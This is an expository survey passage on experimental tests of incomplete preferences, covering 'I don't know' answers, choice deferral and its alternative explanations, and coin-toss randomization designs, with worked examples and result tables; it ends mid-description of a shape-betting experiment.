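The experimenters had to decide what to pay someone who answered "I don't know". If they gave her one of the two gambles at random, she might choose that answer because she liked the randomness. So instead of paying for these comparisons directly, they told subjects that an algorithm would learn from their answers which gambles they liked and use this to determine their payment from a different decision, which they never saw. The algorithm ignored "I don't know" and used the other three kinds of answer.

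Nielsen and Rigotti found that 39 per cent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once. Subjects gave this answer in only 2.1 per cent of comparisons with the $9-or-$11 gamble and 3.3 per cent of those with the $14-or-$2 gamble. Those who ever gave it did so in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons, and nobody did so more than 17 times. Subjects said "exactly the same" in 4.5 per cent of comparisons, excluding comparisons of a gamble with itself.

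Exact ties were more common than gaps. The payoffs were whole dollars, and some people seem to have compared gambles by simple rules, which would make ties more likely. One subject thought the chance of a verb was 50 per cent and followed expected value exactly, and so was indifferent between gambles with the same total payoff. Another was certain that the chance was 40 per cent but still said "I don't know" 14 times. Since she was sure of the odds, she must have had trouble deciding how much risk she liked.

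Uncertainty about the odds explained little of the incompleteness, so better information about the gamble would not have removed most of the "I don't know" answers. Among people who were unsure of their estimate, 43 per cent reported incompleteness at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When the experimenters gave new subjects the exact probability, 37 per cent did so.

### Whether people meant different things by the two answers

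When subjects compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent said "exactly the same" and less than 1 per cent said "I don't know", so subjects could recognise indifference. To check the "I don't know" answer, Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 200 more people and hid some of the payoffs behind symbols, written here as x and y. Subjects knew only that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20.

| Comparison | Strict preference | Exactly the same | I don't know |
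|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| Complicated formulas, first pair | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Complicated formulas, second pair | 39% | 11% | 51% |

People said "I don't know" when a hidden payoff mattered, not simply because it was hidden. In this version, 76 per cent gave that answer at least once, so most people are willing to use it. But the comparisons lacked information that the experimenter could have supplied, or required difficult arithmetic, so the results show that people say "I don't know" when they cannot work out what is on offer. The same answer in the main experiment may not always have meant that someone had no ranking of the options, since some people may have found even the simple gambles hard to evaluate.

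The two gambles were also further apart, on average, when subjects said "I don't know" than when they said "exactly the same". We can measure this distance by plotting each gamble as a point, with one payoff on each axis. For the $14-or-$2 reference gamble, the average distance was 9.2 for "I don't know" and 6.0 for "exactly the same". For the other reference gamble, the averages were 6.3 and 4.7. We would expect this if people find it harder to weigh a large gain in one case against a large loss in the other. It is also evidence against treating "I don't know" as a mere failure to notice a small difference. "I don't know" was also the slowest answer on average.

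The two answers look almost the same on another check. Someone who cannot rank gamble p against reference gamble r should not strictly prefer r to a gamble that pays more than p in every case. When subjects had said "I don't know" about p and stated a strict preference between r and such a better gamble, 87 per cent of those preferences favoured the better gamble. After "exactly the same", 89 per cent did, so both answers were fairly systematic.

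This check leaves out the comparisons that matter most for the small-improvement test, those where subjects still reported no strict preference after one gamble was improved. Counting how often each answer persisted after an improvement would better test whether subjects meant it.

### Forcing an answer to the same questions

The same 639 people also made every comparison with only the first two answers available. Nielsen and Rigotti found more violations of transitivity under this forced choice than when subjects could also say "I don't know". Where subjects stated a strict preference despite having that option, they gave the same answer under forced choice in 86 per cent of comparisons and reversed it in 14 per cent.

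Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal incompleteness that people are not aware of. If so, 95 per cent of subjects had some hidden incompleteness, and only 2 per cent showed none of either kind. The 95 per cent figure is much less informative than the 39 per cent, because random mistakes could also produce it. Suppose everyone had complete preferences but reversed 7 per cent of their answers by mistake, which is half the observed rate. With 45 strict answers each, the chance of at least one reversal would be 1 − 0.93⁴⁵, or about 96 per cent. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out such random variation.

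They also found the most reversals in the comparisons where other subjects most often said "I don't know". This supports the idea that some comparisons are harder than others, but it does not settle why, because people also make more mistakes when two gambles are close in value.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices between simple gambles probably come close to people's actual tastes, since their subjects rarely reported incomplete preferences about such gambles. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary experiments, but it leaves open how well forced choice works for goods of different kinds. Gerasimou's subjects deferred at 12 per cent of two-option menus, several times the rate of "I don't know" answers in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, though the experiments also differed in their subjects and in how they paid them.

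### Whether honest answers paid

A payment scheme is incentive compatible if each subject does best by answering truthfully, whatever her preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti's scheme does not guarantee this. They used one algorithm for some subjects and a second for others, and each has its own problem.

One algorithm estimates how averse to risk a subject is and predicts which of two new gambles she would choose. It assumes that a single number describes her attitude to risk, so it assigns her complete preferences even if hers are incomplete. If she is sure of her ranking, she has a reason to report it, because a better estimate should get her a better gamble. She has less reason to say "I don't know" when she is unsure. Guessing may shift the estimate, but only between attitudes to risk that she cannot choose between anyway, so she may have no clear reason to think that it would hurt her.

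The other algorithm assumes no particular form of utility. It builds a set of gambles that should be better than the reference gamble and a set that should be worse. If a subject says she prefers gamble p to the reference, the algorithm adds to the better set a gamble that pays at least as much as p in every case. The experimenters then pay her with a gamble drawn from one of the sets. Her answers thus affect which gambles she can receive, and a subject who understood this might do better by claiming a preference she did not have.

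Subjects received only a general description of the algorithm unless they clicked for more detail. About 27 per cent clicked, and they were roughly 7 percentage points more likely to report incompleteness than those who didn't. Reading the details may have made people more willing to say "I don't know", or careful people may be more likely both to click and to say "I don't know".

In reply, Nielsen and Rigotti claim only that the scheme is "behaviorally incentive compatible", meaning that people answer truthfully under it in practice. As evidence, they cite people's sensible answers about identical gambles and hidden payoffs, and the statistically indistinguishable results from the two algorithms. They also asked people to explain their answers. Of those who had used "I don't know", 75 per cent said they did not know which gamble they preferred, and 17 per cent said they did not know how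 to compare them. Of those who never used it, 91 per cent said they always preferred one gamble, and less than 1 per cent said they distrusted what the algorithm would do.

This is good evidence that few people tried to game the scheme, but weaker evidence that the payment made them answer carefully. If two algorithms with different incentives lead to the same answers, subjects may have been ignoring the incentives altogether, and then the experiment was closer to a well-designed survey. A survey can still be informative, but it doesn't stop people with a real gap in their preferences from inventing a preference, or bored people from clicking "I don't know".

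Karni and Vierø describe incentive-compatible ways to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are, both overall and separately for beliefs and tastes. In 2022, Nielsen and Rigotti wrote that they knew of no behavioural test of methods of this kind for eliciting imprecise beliefs. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill instead use an incentive-compatible mechanism to identify the choices that broad classes of complete preferences allow. They interpret choices outside that set as evidence that the person cannot rank the options. In their experiment, even flexible models of complete preferences often could not account for choices that violated standard expected utility. The mechanism does not depend on people saying truthfully that they don't know, but it can miss someone with incomplete preferences who happens to choose within the set.

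## Other reasons for deferring, and how to control for them

A subject who pays to defer gives better evidence of hesitation than one who only says "I don't know", since saying so carries little risk. But she may have complete preferences and still pay to defer, because she expects to learn which option she likes more, dislikes everything on the menu, finds the menu too long, or feels uneasy about committing herself. Each motive leads to deferral on somewhat different menus, so an experimenter can look for it by choosing suitable menus.

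### Expecting to learn what one likes

Suppose Vera thinks there is an even chance that x will turn out to be worth €10 to her and y €6, and an even chance of the reverse. Each option is worth €8 to her on average, so today she is indifferent between them. If she waits until she knows which is worth more, she can take the one worth €10. She will therefore pay up to €2 to wait, although her preferences are complete.

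How much she will pay depends on how the two values move together. The table varies the example.

| What she expects to learn | Best commitment today | Waiting | Most she will pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is worth 10 and y 6, or x 6 and y 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Each is worth 10 or 6, independently of the other | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Both are worth 10, or both are worth 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| x is worth 11 and y 6, or x 7 and y 10 | 9 (x) | 10.5 | 1.5 |

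In the last row, she strictly prefers x today and still pays to wait. In the third row, she is just as unsure what the options are worth, but waiting is useless because their ranking cannot change.

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, so waiting is worth half the average gap an indifferent person expects to find between the options. A bonus of 50 cents will stop her from waiting only if she expects the options to turn out less than €1 apart on average. That is a small gap for most goods, so a small bonus alone does not rule out taste uncertainty.

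The obvious control is to ensure that the subject can't learn anything new about the options between her first decision and her last. Paying in money also helps, since she is unlikely to change her mind about liking it, though her appetite for risk may change. Raising the bonus for choosing immediately would discourage her from waiting, but it would also discourage people who have no ranking and hope to form one.

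People might also defer because they like keeping options open, whatever is on the menu. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, tested whether one person can like flexibility on some menus and dislike having a choice on others. They found that attitudes to choice vary across menus and depend on how the person ranks the options. This is evidence against a uniform liking for flexibility, but not against taste uncertainty, since Vera would also pay to keep some menus open and not others.

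### Options that are not good enough

Besides the rule of dominant choice, Gerasimou describes two other models of deferral, both for people with complete preferences. In the undesirability model, a person has a threshold option, x*, which is the same for every menu. She takes the best option on a menu if it is strictly better than x*, and otherwise defers.

This is ordinary utility maximisation with one extra option. If we treat "take nothing" as an option worth as much as x*, all her decisions satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, unlike Schelling's in the bookshop.

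In the overload model, each menu A has a complexity ψ(A), and the person has a limit n. She takes the best option if ψ(A) is no greater than n, and otherwise defers. Complexity might be the number of options or the time needed to go through them. Gerasimou requires that a single option is never too complex and that adding options never makes a menu simpler. He illustrates the idea with a former shoe salesman's letter to a newspaper, which said his first lesson was never to show a customer more than three pairs.

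Suppose three people all defer when offered the menu {a, b, c}. Nora cannot rank any two of the three options. Per finds none of them good enough. Ola ranks all three but can cope with only two options at a time. All three people prefer a fourth option, g, to a, b and c, and Per finds g good enough.

| Menu | Nora (incompleteness) | Per (undesirability) | Ola (overload) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | Takes a | Defers | Takes a |
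| {a, b} | Defers | Defers | Takes the better one |
| {a, b, c} | Defers | Defers | Defers |
| {a, b, c, g} | Takes g | Takes g | Defers |

An experimenter can identify Per by offering him single options. If he rejects {a, b, c}, he must also reject every smaller menu made from it, including a alone. An experimenter can also avoid the problem by offering money. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, use lotteries over sums of money and argue that unattractive prizes would not be anyone's reason for deferring there.

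In the headset experiments, disliking the options gave subjects no financial reason to defer, though dislike may explain some of the deferrals when only one headset was offered.

The single-option test can mislead because people may refuse an acceptable option when it is the only one offered. *Single Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) found that offering consumers only one option makes them want to look for others. A shopper may refuse a Sony DVD player offered alone even though she finds it good enough and would take it if another model were beside it. The experimenter can easily recognise this pattern by also offering the pair. Taking x from {x, y} but refusing x alone contradicts all three of Gerasimou's models, because each requires that someone who would take an option from a menu would also take it from any smaller menu that contains it.

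Mochon also found that people who first see a single option continue to search more, even after other options appear. Single-option menus should therefore come late in a session, or at least not first.

The wording of the menus also matters when people defer because they find the options undesirable. Gerasimou mentions evidence that the same two options can seem unattractive when their bad features stand out and acceptable when their good features do. Per's threshold would then shift from menu to menu, and he could reject a pair but accept each option alone, as Nora does. Describing each option in the same words on every menu removes most of this problem.

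### Menus that are too long

Ola is harder to identify than the table suggests, because a menu's complexity may not depend on how many options it has. Gerasimou gives an example with four options w, x, y and z. A person takes w from {w, x}, takes y from {y, z}, takes any option offered alone and defers on every other menu. Two models fit her decisions perfectly. In one, she ranks w above x and y above z and leaves every other pair unranked. In the other, she has a complete ranking but finds every menu too complex except those two pairs and the single options.

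Only incompleteness fits another of his examples, in which a person takes w whenever it is available and otherwise defers whenever the menu has two or more options. If {x, y} were too complex for her, {w, x, y} would have to be too complex as well, yet she picks w from it. Adding an excellent option to a menu that a subject has deferred on is therefore a good test of the overload model.

It is a weaker test for overload, because overloaded people may spot the excellent option and take it without looking at the rest. Gerasimou concedes this and cites research in which the effects of a large menu disappear once it contains a clear favourite. A better test is to start with a pair from which the subject readily takes a, then add options that she ranks below a. Under dominant choice she keeps taking a, however many options are added. If she is prone to overload, she should eventually start to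 defer.

Menu size did not affect deferral in the headset experiments. Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated how the odds of deferring changed with the size of the menu, its place in the sequence and the version of the experiment. They used all 4,004 decisions by the 154 free-choice subjects and controlled for each subject's score on an indecisiveness questionnaire. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The ranges are calculated from their standard errors.

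| Comparison | Odds ratio for deferring | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Three headsets rather than two | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Four rather than two | 0.92 | 0.74 to 1.15 |
| Five rather than two | 0.97 | 0.72 to 1.30 |
| Last menu rather than first | About 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| 2018 version rather than 2013–14 | 1.20 | 0.57 to 2.52 |

The figures for menu size are fairly precise, and they show no sign of the shoe salesman's limit of three. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, subjects even deferred less on larger menus. Overload is therefore unlikely to explain most deferrals in these experiments, though it could easily matter in a shop with fifty headsets.

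### Conflict between two good options

The idea that a hard trade-off itself makes people defer a choice comes from psychology. Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued in *Choice under Conflict* that people are more likely to delay a choice or look for new alternatives when the choice involves more conflict. In several studies, they found that enlarging or improving a menu could make people defer more. In one, subjects considered renting a flat and could wait to see others. More chose to wait when the experimenters added a second flat that differed in rent and distance from campus.

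Nobody who maximises utility under fixed knowledge would do this, since the first flat is no worse than before. Dominant choice predicts it for anyone who cannot rank the two flats, but a dislike of trade-offs predicts it too. A person may know exactly how much rent she would pay to live ten minutes closer to campus and still find it painful to give up either the money or the time.

In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) investigated why the second option is so troublesome. Across seven studies, over 1,300 students imagined buying products or making similar choices, and they could always decline to choose. The table gives simple averages over the four choices in each study except one, in which thirty students thought aloud.

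| Change | Students in the study | Declined without the change | Declined with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an equally attractive product | 190 | 41% | 52% |
| Adding an inferior product | 190 | 41% | 28% |
| Adding an equally attractive product, after all had seen the same five | 300 | 36% | 47% |
| Adding an inferior product, after all had seen the same five | 300 | 36% | 18% |
| Rating every feature before choosing | 190 | 38% | 55% |
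| Allowing a choice of both options | 280 | 45% | 23% |
| Pricing the features before choosing | 190 | 45% | 30% |
| Pricing the features, with one product clearly better | 160 | 19% | 16% |

Dhar showed some students the same five products at the start because a second product can also change what people believe about the rest of the market. Someone who sees two good loudspeakers on sale may conclude that there are many other good offers and keep looking. This seems to be part of why people deferred in his first study. When he added a second, equally attractive pair of loudspeakers, the share who wanted to search for other brands rose from 13 per cent to about 40 per cent, while the share who wanted more information fell. But the effect of the second product was just as large when everyone already knew what else was available.

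Dhar found that people deferred no more often when products differed on four features than when they differed on two, which suggests that trade-offs alone don't make people hesitate. He concluded that people defer when two options seem about equally attractive overall, whatever the number of trade-offs. Comments from students who thought aloud give this some support. Those who declined to choose between two equally good products had expressed about as many favourable thoughts about one as about the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose had expressed clearly more about one of them (2.6 and 1.4).

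Pricing the features is the most useful of these manipulations here. Before choosing, students said, for example, how many extra dollars they would pay for one more outgoing message on an answering machine. If people defer because giving something up is painful, pricing the features should not reduce deferral much. If they defer because they have no exchange rate between the features, working one out should reduce deferral a great deal, but make no difference where one product is clearly better. Dhar's results fit the second account. But the prices may have worked by giving students reasons to choose, even if their preferences were complete all along. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposes that people who have to choose look for reasons and construct them if necessary.

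We cannot apply Dhar's figures to experiments in which deferring costs money. His students chose between imaginary products and paid nothing to decline, so an indifferent student could decline as readily as one who could not rank the products.

*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* casts serious doubt on earlier findings that conflict between options makes people more likely to defer. It reports 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants. Some compared two conflicting options with a single option, some compared them with a pair that has a clear winner, and others tested the effect of harder trade-offs. The paper calls for more research before anyone treats the link between conflict and deferral as robust.

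This weakens the case that conflict makes people with complete preferences defer. It weakens a common argument for dominant choice just as much, because Gerasimou and others cite the same psychological studies as evidence that people behave like Schelling in the bookshop. Experiments with real stakes now provide better evidence. Dohmen and Gerasimou's 308 subjects in Britain and Germany faced an expected cost for deferring. They seldom deferred, and did so mainly when no lottery on the menu was plainly better than the rest or when the lotteries were complicated.

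A subject who defers even when one option is clearly better is probably not hesitating over how to rank the options, so every experiment on deferral should include some pairs with a clear winner. Subjects should also have plenty of time, because a tight limit could make an undecided subject look decided. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found over five studies that time pressure lowers deferral when conflict is high but not when it is low. They link this to people relying more on rules that do not weigh one feature against another.

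### Regret and the pull towards inaction

Someone with complete preferences may also defer to avoid regret. Suppose she values a concert ticket and a restaurant voucher equally, but will feel €2 worse if she picks one today and the other turns out to have been better. If she thinks the chance of that is one half, her expected regret is €1, so she will defer even if it means giving up a 50-cent bonus.

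A subject can regret a pick only if she finds out what she missed. In the 2013–14 headset experiment subjects could try all the headsets on the drawn menu and so discover that they had picked badly, but in the 2018 experiment they could not. With lotteries, the experimenter can play out only the lottery that the subject receives. Deferring also gives little protection from regret when she must eventually pick, as in all the experiments with a second decision. It helps only if she expects the later pick to be better, or to feel less like her own fault.

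Dhar adds that people seem to prefer an outcome that follows from doing nothing to the same outcome when it follows from an action. Doing nothing keeps options open and spares a person responsibility for a poor choice. He suggests that this preference is stronger when the available options are close in appeal. Experimenters can reduce its effect by making deferral an explicit answer that takes as much effort as any other, like "I'm not choosing now" in the headset experiments. If the preference were strong whatever the options, people would often defer even when one option in a pair was clearly better.

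This control does not work for every motive. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit, and whether or not the options conflicted. Importance made no difference only when one option was clearly dominant. A person who defers because a decision is important would therefore pass the clear-winner test and still defer on other pairs that she ranks.

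To detect a subject who defers because a choice is important, an experimenter needs pairs that she ranks firmly although neither option is better on every feature. For most people, a well-paid job with slightly less free time and a badly paid job with slightly more would be such a pair. If she starts to defer on these pairs when the stakes go up, the importance of the choice is a likelier cause than incomplete preferences. Keeping the stakes modest and equal across menus also reduces the problem, which may be one advantage of experiments with headsets over experiments with careers.

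### What subjects learn before the final choice

The two headset experiments roughly test whether people defer to gather information, because only the first let them try the goods before the final choice. Deferral was about as common in the second, so gathering information was probably not the main motive.

The comparison cannot show that information had no effect, because the fee also changed and the regression gives a wide range for the last comparison. Subjects deferred at about one menu in six. At the top of the range, the 2018 version would have doubled this to one in three, and at the bottom it would have cut it to about one in ten.

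People can also learn about their own tastes just by thinking. If subjects deferred because they had not yet worked out what they liked, they should have deferred less as the session went on. But the odds of deferring hardly changed with a menu's position in the session, although forced-choice subjects did become more consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou found the same pattern more clearly when they showed each subject 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times, with no feedback. Between the first round and the last, the share of subjects whose choices fitted a strict ranking nearly doubled, to 57.5 per cent, while the rate of deferral remained stable. Practice seems to have helped people choose more consistently without making them more willing to choose, which is some evidence against the view that deferral is mostly a stage on the way to a ranking. However, deferral was rare from the start,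 so it had little room to fall.

A subject may defer to save the effort of thinking. Hard menus take more effort than easy ones, so a lazy subject with complete preferences would defer on much the same menus as Nora. The fee in the headset experiments did little to discourage this, because it rarely applied. Experimenters can control for it by using fewer menus and rewarding every subject, so that a subject who defers is likely to pay the fee.

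### The criticism of designs spread over time

Halevy and colleagues object to all experiments in which a subject defers first and chooses later, including those with headsets, gift cards and a week's delay. They argue that the passage of time allows for unstable preferences, learning that takes effort, and a liking for flexibility or randomisation. Any of these can lead someone with complete preferences to defer.

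Repeating menus partly addresses the worry about unstable preferences. If a subject's tastes drift, she should reverse her picks when the same menu returns, and the menus on which she defers should change too. If she instead has one unranked pair, she should defer on that pair each time until she resolves it. About a quarter of Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects behaved as if they were following a single complete ranking, sometimes with ties, in all 75 decisions, so at least some people's tastes can be stable for a session. Tastes may still change over a week, which makes Danan and Ziegelmeyer's design more vulnerable to drift than designs that finish on the same day.

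Some subjects may defer because they like flexibility in general. To test for this, an experimenter can offer two copies of the same item, such as identical headsets in boxes of different colours. Subjects rank the copies equally and can't learn anything useful by waiting, so anyone who pays to keep the choice open must value the choosing itself or have misunderstood the rules. For other pairs, the experimenter can limit what subjects could gain from flexibility by withholding new information and raising the fee for deferring.

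Costly learning is the hardest reason to remove, because the experimenter can withhold new facts but cannot stop a subject from thinking between decisions. Suppose Vera expects to find out by reflection alone whether x is worth €10 to her and y €6, or the reverse. Nora has no ranking of x and y but expects reflection to give her one. The two behave alike. Both take either option when it is offered alone, and both take a clearly better third option when there is one. Neither pays to choose between two identical boxes. Both defer on {x, y} whenever it appears until they have made up their minds, but commit if the fee for deferring is high enough.

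So none of the controls on this list rules out taste uncertainty that a person can resolve by thinking. Vera and Nora now differ only in what they would do today if they could not wait. Vera already values each option at exactly €8, so adding 50 cents to x would settle her choice, while Nora might still take either.

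## Cross-checks that involve no waiting

To separate people like Vera and Nora, several experimenters have replaced the option to wait with an option to let a coin toss decide, which leaves no time to learn anything.

Suppose a subject can take x, take y, or let a fair coin decide. Ida prefers y, so she refuses the toss, which would give her x half the time. Tom is indifferent and may accept the toss, but he won't pay for it, because x and y are free and just as good. If x comes with 50 cents, he takes x, and so does Vera.

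Some people with complete preferences gain from a coin toss. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person wins €20 if she guesses the colour of the ball drawn. If she is cautious, she judges each bet by the lowest chance of winning she thinks possible, say 40 per cent, so each is worth €8 to her. If a coin picks her colour, she has exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. That is worth €10 to her, so she would pay up to €2 for the toss. Economists call such preferences convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any random mixture of the two.

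| Person | Free toss between x and y | Free toss after a small bonus on x | Pays for a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, who prefers y | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Tom or Vera, indifferent today | May accept | Refuses and takes x | No |
| Someone with complete preferences that favour mixing | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Nora, who has no ranking | May accept | May accept | Depends on how she settles unranked choices |

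The last cell causes most of the difficulty because experimenters have made opposite assumptions about it. As a result, the same payment has counted as evidence for incomplete preferences in one study and against them in another.

### Tossing a coin or simply picking

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that someone who always randomises between options she cannot compare may make a series of decisions that loses her money, even though tossing a coin seems a natural way to choose without a ranking.

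In Mandler's sequence of trades, Nora swapped job C (8, 3) for A (2, 7) and then A for B (7, 2), which is worse than C. If she tosses a coin at each offer instead, she still has a one-in-four chance of ending up with B. If she does, she would pay to get C back, and the offers can start again.

Danan's remedy is to select an option deliberately. Nora might decide, for the purpose of choosing, to count each point of free time as two points of pay. A then scores 16, C 14 and B 11, so she swaps C for A, refuses B and never pays to undo anything. Tom doesn't have this problem because he ranks the options equally, and Danan finds that randomising between equally ranked options is no worse than selecting one.

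So an undecided person has a reason not to toss a coin, and her refusal is no evidence that she has a ranking. The reason is weaker in a laboratory, where a single toss usually settles the choice, but she may still pick for herself out of habit.

### Mixing in more than one row

One coin toss cannot separate Tom from Nora, but offering a toss at every step of a ladder of improvements can.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave subjects a list of 21 choices, one per row, between two urns of 100 balls. Each subject picked red or black as her winning colour, and drawing a ball of that colour paid €15. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first row, 95 red and 5 black in the second, and so on down to 100 black balls. Urn B was the same in every row. A colleague with no other part in the experiment had filled and sealed it, and nobody else knew its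 contents. Subjects could choose either urn or a middle answer, "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device pick the urn. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn row.

If a subject thinks urn B is as good as a 45 per cent chance of winning, she should take urn A in every row where it offers a higher chance than that and urn B in every row where urn A offers a lower one, so she can be indifferent in one row at most. About half the subjects chose the middle answer more than once.

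Cettolin and Riedl checked several other explanations. Some people barely react to changes in probability, so several rows might look the same to them. The experimenters measured this insensitivity with 33 lotteries and found it too weak to explain the results. They also ran a version with a safe payment in place of the unknown urn. If subjects had made mistakes or failed to notice small differences, they should have chosen the middle answer repeatedly there too, but they hardly ever did.

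The cautious bettor from the urn example would not use the middle answer repeatedly either. Tossing a coin between red and black protects her against an unfavourable urn, but tossing between her bet and a known 45 per cent chance does not. Her preferences satisfy certainty independence, which means that mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes how she ranks them. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), therefore describes repeated use of the middle answer as inconsistent with the combination of complete preferences and certainty independence. A person with complete preferences could still use it repeatedly if she liked mixing with a known lottery.

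Halevy and colleagues describe a further experiment that tests for this by measuring how much subjects would pay to mix. Someone with complete preferences who mixes in several rows cannot be indifferent in all of them, so she must prefer the mixture in some and should pay something for it. The test assumes that nobody with complete preferences would value the mixture at zero, so it treats a subject who would pay nothing as having incomplete preferences. But a subject with complete preferences can look undecided if mixing is worth 3 cents to her and the smallest fee is 10 cents, because she will refuse to pay. The test can also miss undecided people who do pay.

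### Wide ranges and two ways to read them

Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, used the same row-by-row method with ordinary gambles. In one question, subjects chose between a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances and a sure amount that changed from row to row. They could randomise in any row. A majority of subjects randomised in a majority of questions, over ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large".

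This is hard to reconcile with Cettolin and Riedl's version with safe payments, where almost nobody used the middle answer more than once. The wording may be part of the reason, since a subject who wants to leave a choice to chance may hesitate to click "I am indifferent", especially if she has a different reason for wanting to do so. Danan and Ziegelmeyer also found undecided subjects when they asked people to choose between lotteries and sure sums and let them postpone the choice. Whether people seem undecided about simple gambles thus appears to depend a good deal on the options the experimenter gives them for responding.

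A wide range also doesn't show why someone mixes. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their subjects may have had either incomplete preferences or complete, convex ones. According to Halevy and colleagues, Agranov and Ortoleva also point out that the two may be connected, because some models of complete, convex preferences describe a person who starts with incomplete preferences and completes them cautiously.

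A model in Qiu (2019), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, makes the connection concrete. A person has two "selves" with different tastes and gives them equal weight. One values option x at 1 and the other values it at 0. Both value a sure payment at y. She may choose any chance λ of getting x, with the sure payment otherwise. If v₁ and v₂ are the average values of the result to the two selves, she maximises

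½(1 − e^(−v₁)) + ½(1 − e^(−v₂)).

The curve flattens as v rises, so a loss to one self counts for more than an equal gain to the other. She does best with λ = ln((1 − y)/y) if this is between 0 and 1.

| Value of the sure payment, y | Best chance of getting x |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 85% |
| 0.40 | 41% |
| 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

She strictly prefers a mixture at every value of y between about 0.27 and 0.50. The formula gives every option and every mixture a number, so her choices follow a complete ranking. But her two selves still disagree about x. Her preferences are complete if we mean that ranking, and incomplete if we mean the comparisons on which both selves agree. An experimenter who sees only the mixing cannot decide between these descriptions.

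In Qiu's experiment, subjects set the chances of receiving either €20 in a month or an immediate payment of between €11 and €20. Most of them gave both payments some chance at two or more of the immediate amounts, and they gave the later payment a smaller chance as the immediate one rose.

### Paying for a chosen mixture

In *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, Ong and Qiu (2023) assume that undecided people want to randomize between their options and will pay to do so. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other, the receiver, accepts or rejects. If the receiver rejects, neither player gets anything. A receiver who gets a low offer may want the money but resent the unfair split.

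Suppose the receiver of an offer has two selves. The self that wants money values accepting at 5 and rejecting at 0, and the self that wants fairness values accepting at 0 and rejecting at 5. If she judges each decision by the self that likes it less, accepting and rejecting both score 0. Accepting with a 50 per cent chance scores 2.5, so she should pay for that option.

The experiment had 96 receivers and three stages:

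1. Each receiver accepted or rejected every offer from €0 to €10.
2. She went through the offers again and could now choose any chance of accepting, in steps of 10 percentage points.
3. The computer drew one offer, and she stated the highest fee, up to €2, that she would pay to use her stage 2 answer instead of her stage 1 answer.

Most receivers (86.5 per cent) mixed for at least two of the eleven offers, and the average receiver mixed for about five. Receivers usually gave better offers a higher chance of acceptance. The median chance was 10 per cent for an offer of €3, 60 per cent for €5 and 100 per cent for €8.

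| Chance of accepting the unequal offer drawn | Receivers | Would pay a fee | Median fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 49 | 4 | Would not switch even for free |
| 10–30% | 19 | 13 | €0.20 |
| 40–60% | 10 | 9 | €0.80 |
| 70–90% | 18 | 9 | €0.10 |

Of the 47 receivers who had mixed at the offer drawn, 31 would pay, some of them a large sum relative to the stakes. Among the first 50 receivers, those who chose a 40–60 per cent chance and were at least willing to use it for free would give up a median of 42 per cent of their expected payoff, according to an earlier paper, *Indifference or indecisiveness: a strict discrimination* (Qiu and Ong, 2017).

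A receiver might also pay because she regrets her stage 1 answer and her mixture mostly reverses it. This was probably uncommon, since receivers who chose 0 or 100 per cent in stage 2 could also pay for a reversal, and only 4 of 49 did.

The game has two advantages over experiments with gambles. The outcomes of accepting and rejecting are both certain, so randomizing between them produces a simple lottery instead of a lottery over lotteries. A receiver also cannot discover later that the other answer would have paid more than she expected, which removes one motive for leaving the choice to chance.

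Ong and Qiu claim that paying for the mixture strictly separates indecisiveness from indifference, and it does, because an indifferent receiver gains nothing from the mixture. But it doesn't separate indecisiveness from a complete preference for mixing. A receiver might know that she wants to punish a mean offer in proportion to how mean it is, and a 30 per cent chance of acceptance does that better than accepting or rejecting outright. Ong and Qiu cite experiments in which people gave up some of their chance of winning to make a procedure fairer. Under Cettolin and Riedl's test, Ong and Qiu's paying receivers would have counted as having complete preferences.

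### Bets on which shape is larger

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill avoid having to assume what undecided people do, because they look only for answers that complete preferences could not produce.

Their 218 subjects, all students at the University of Toronto, saw two shapes on a screen in each of 12 rounds. One shape had the larger area, and a correct bet could win 30 Canadian dollars. Since everyone prefers more money, any difficulty had to come from beliefs about the shapes, not from taste. Each round had three questions:

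- **The left bet.** The subject compared a bet on the left shape with a lottery that won the same prize with a known chance r. She reported a lower and an upper bound for r, which could be the same number.
- **The right bet.** She did the same for a bet on the right shape.
- **Left against right.** She chose one of the two bets or set her own odds for a random draw between them.

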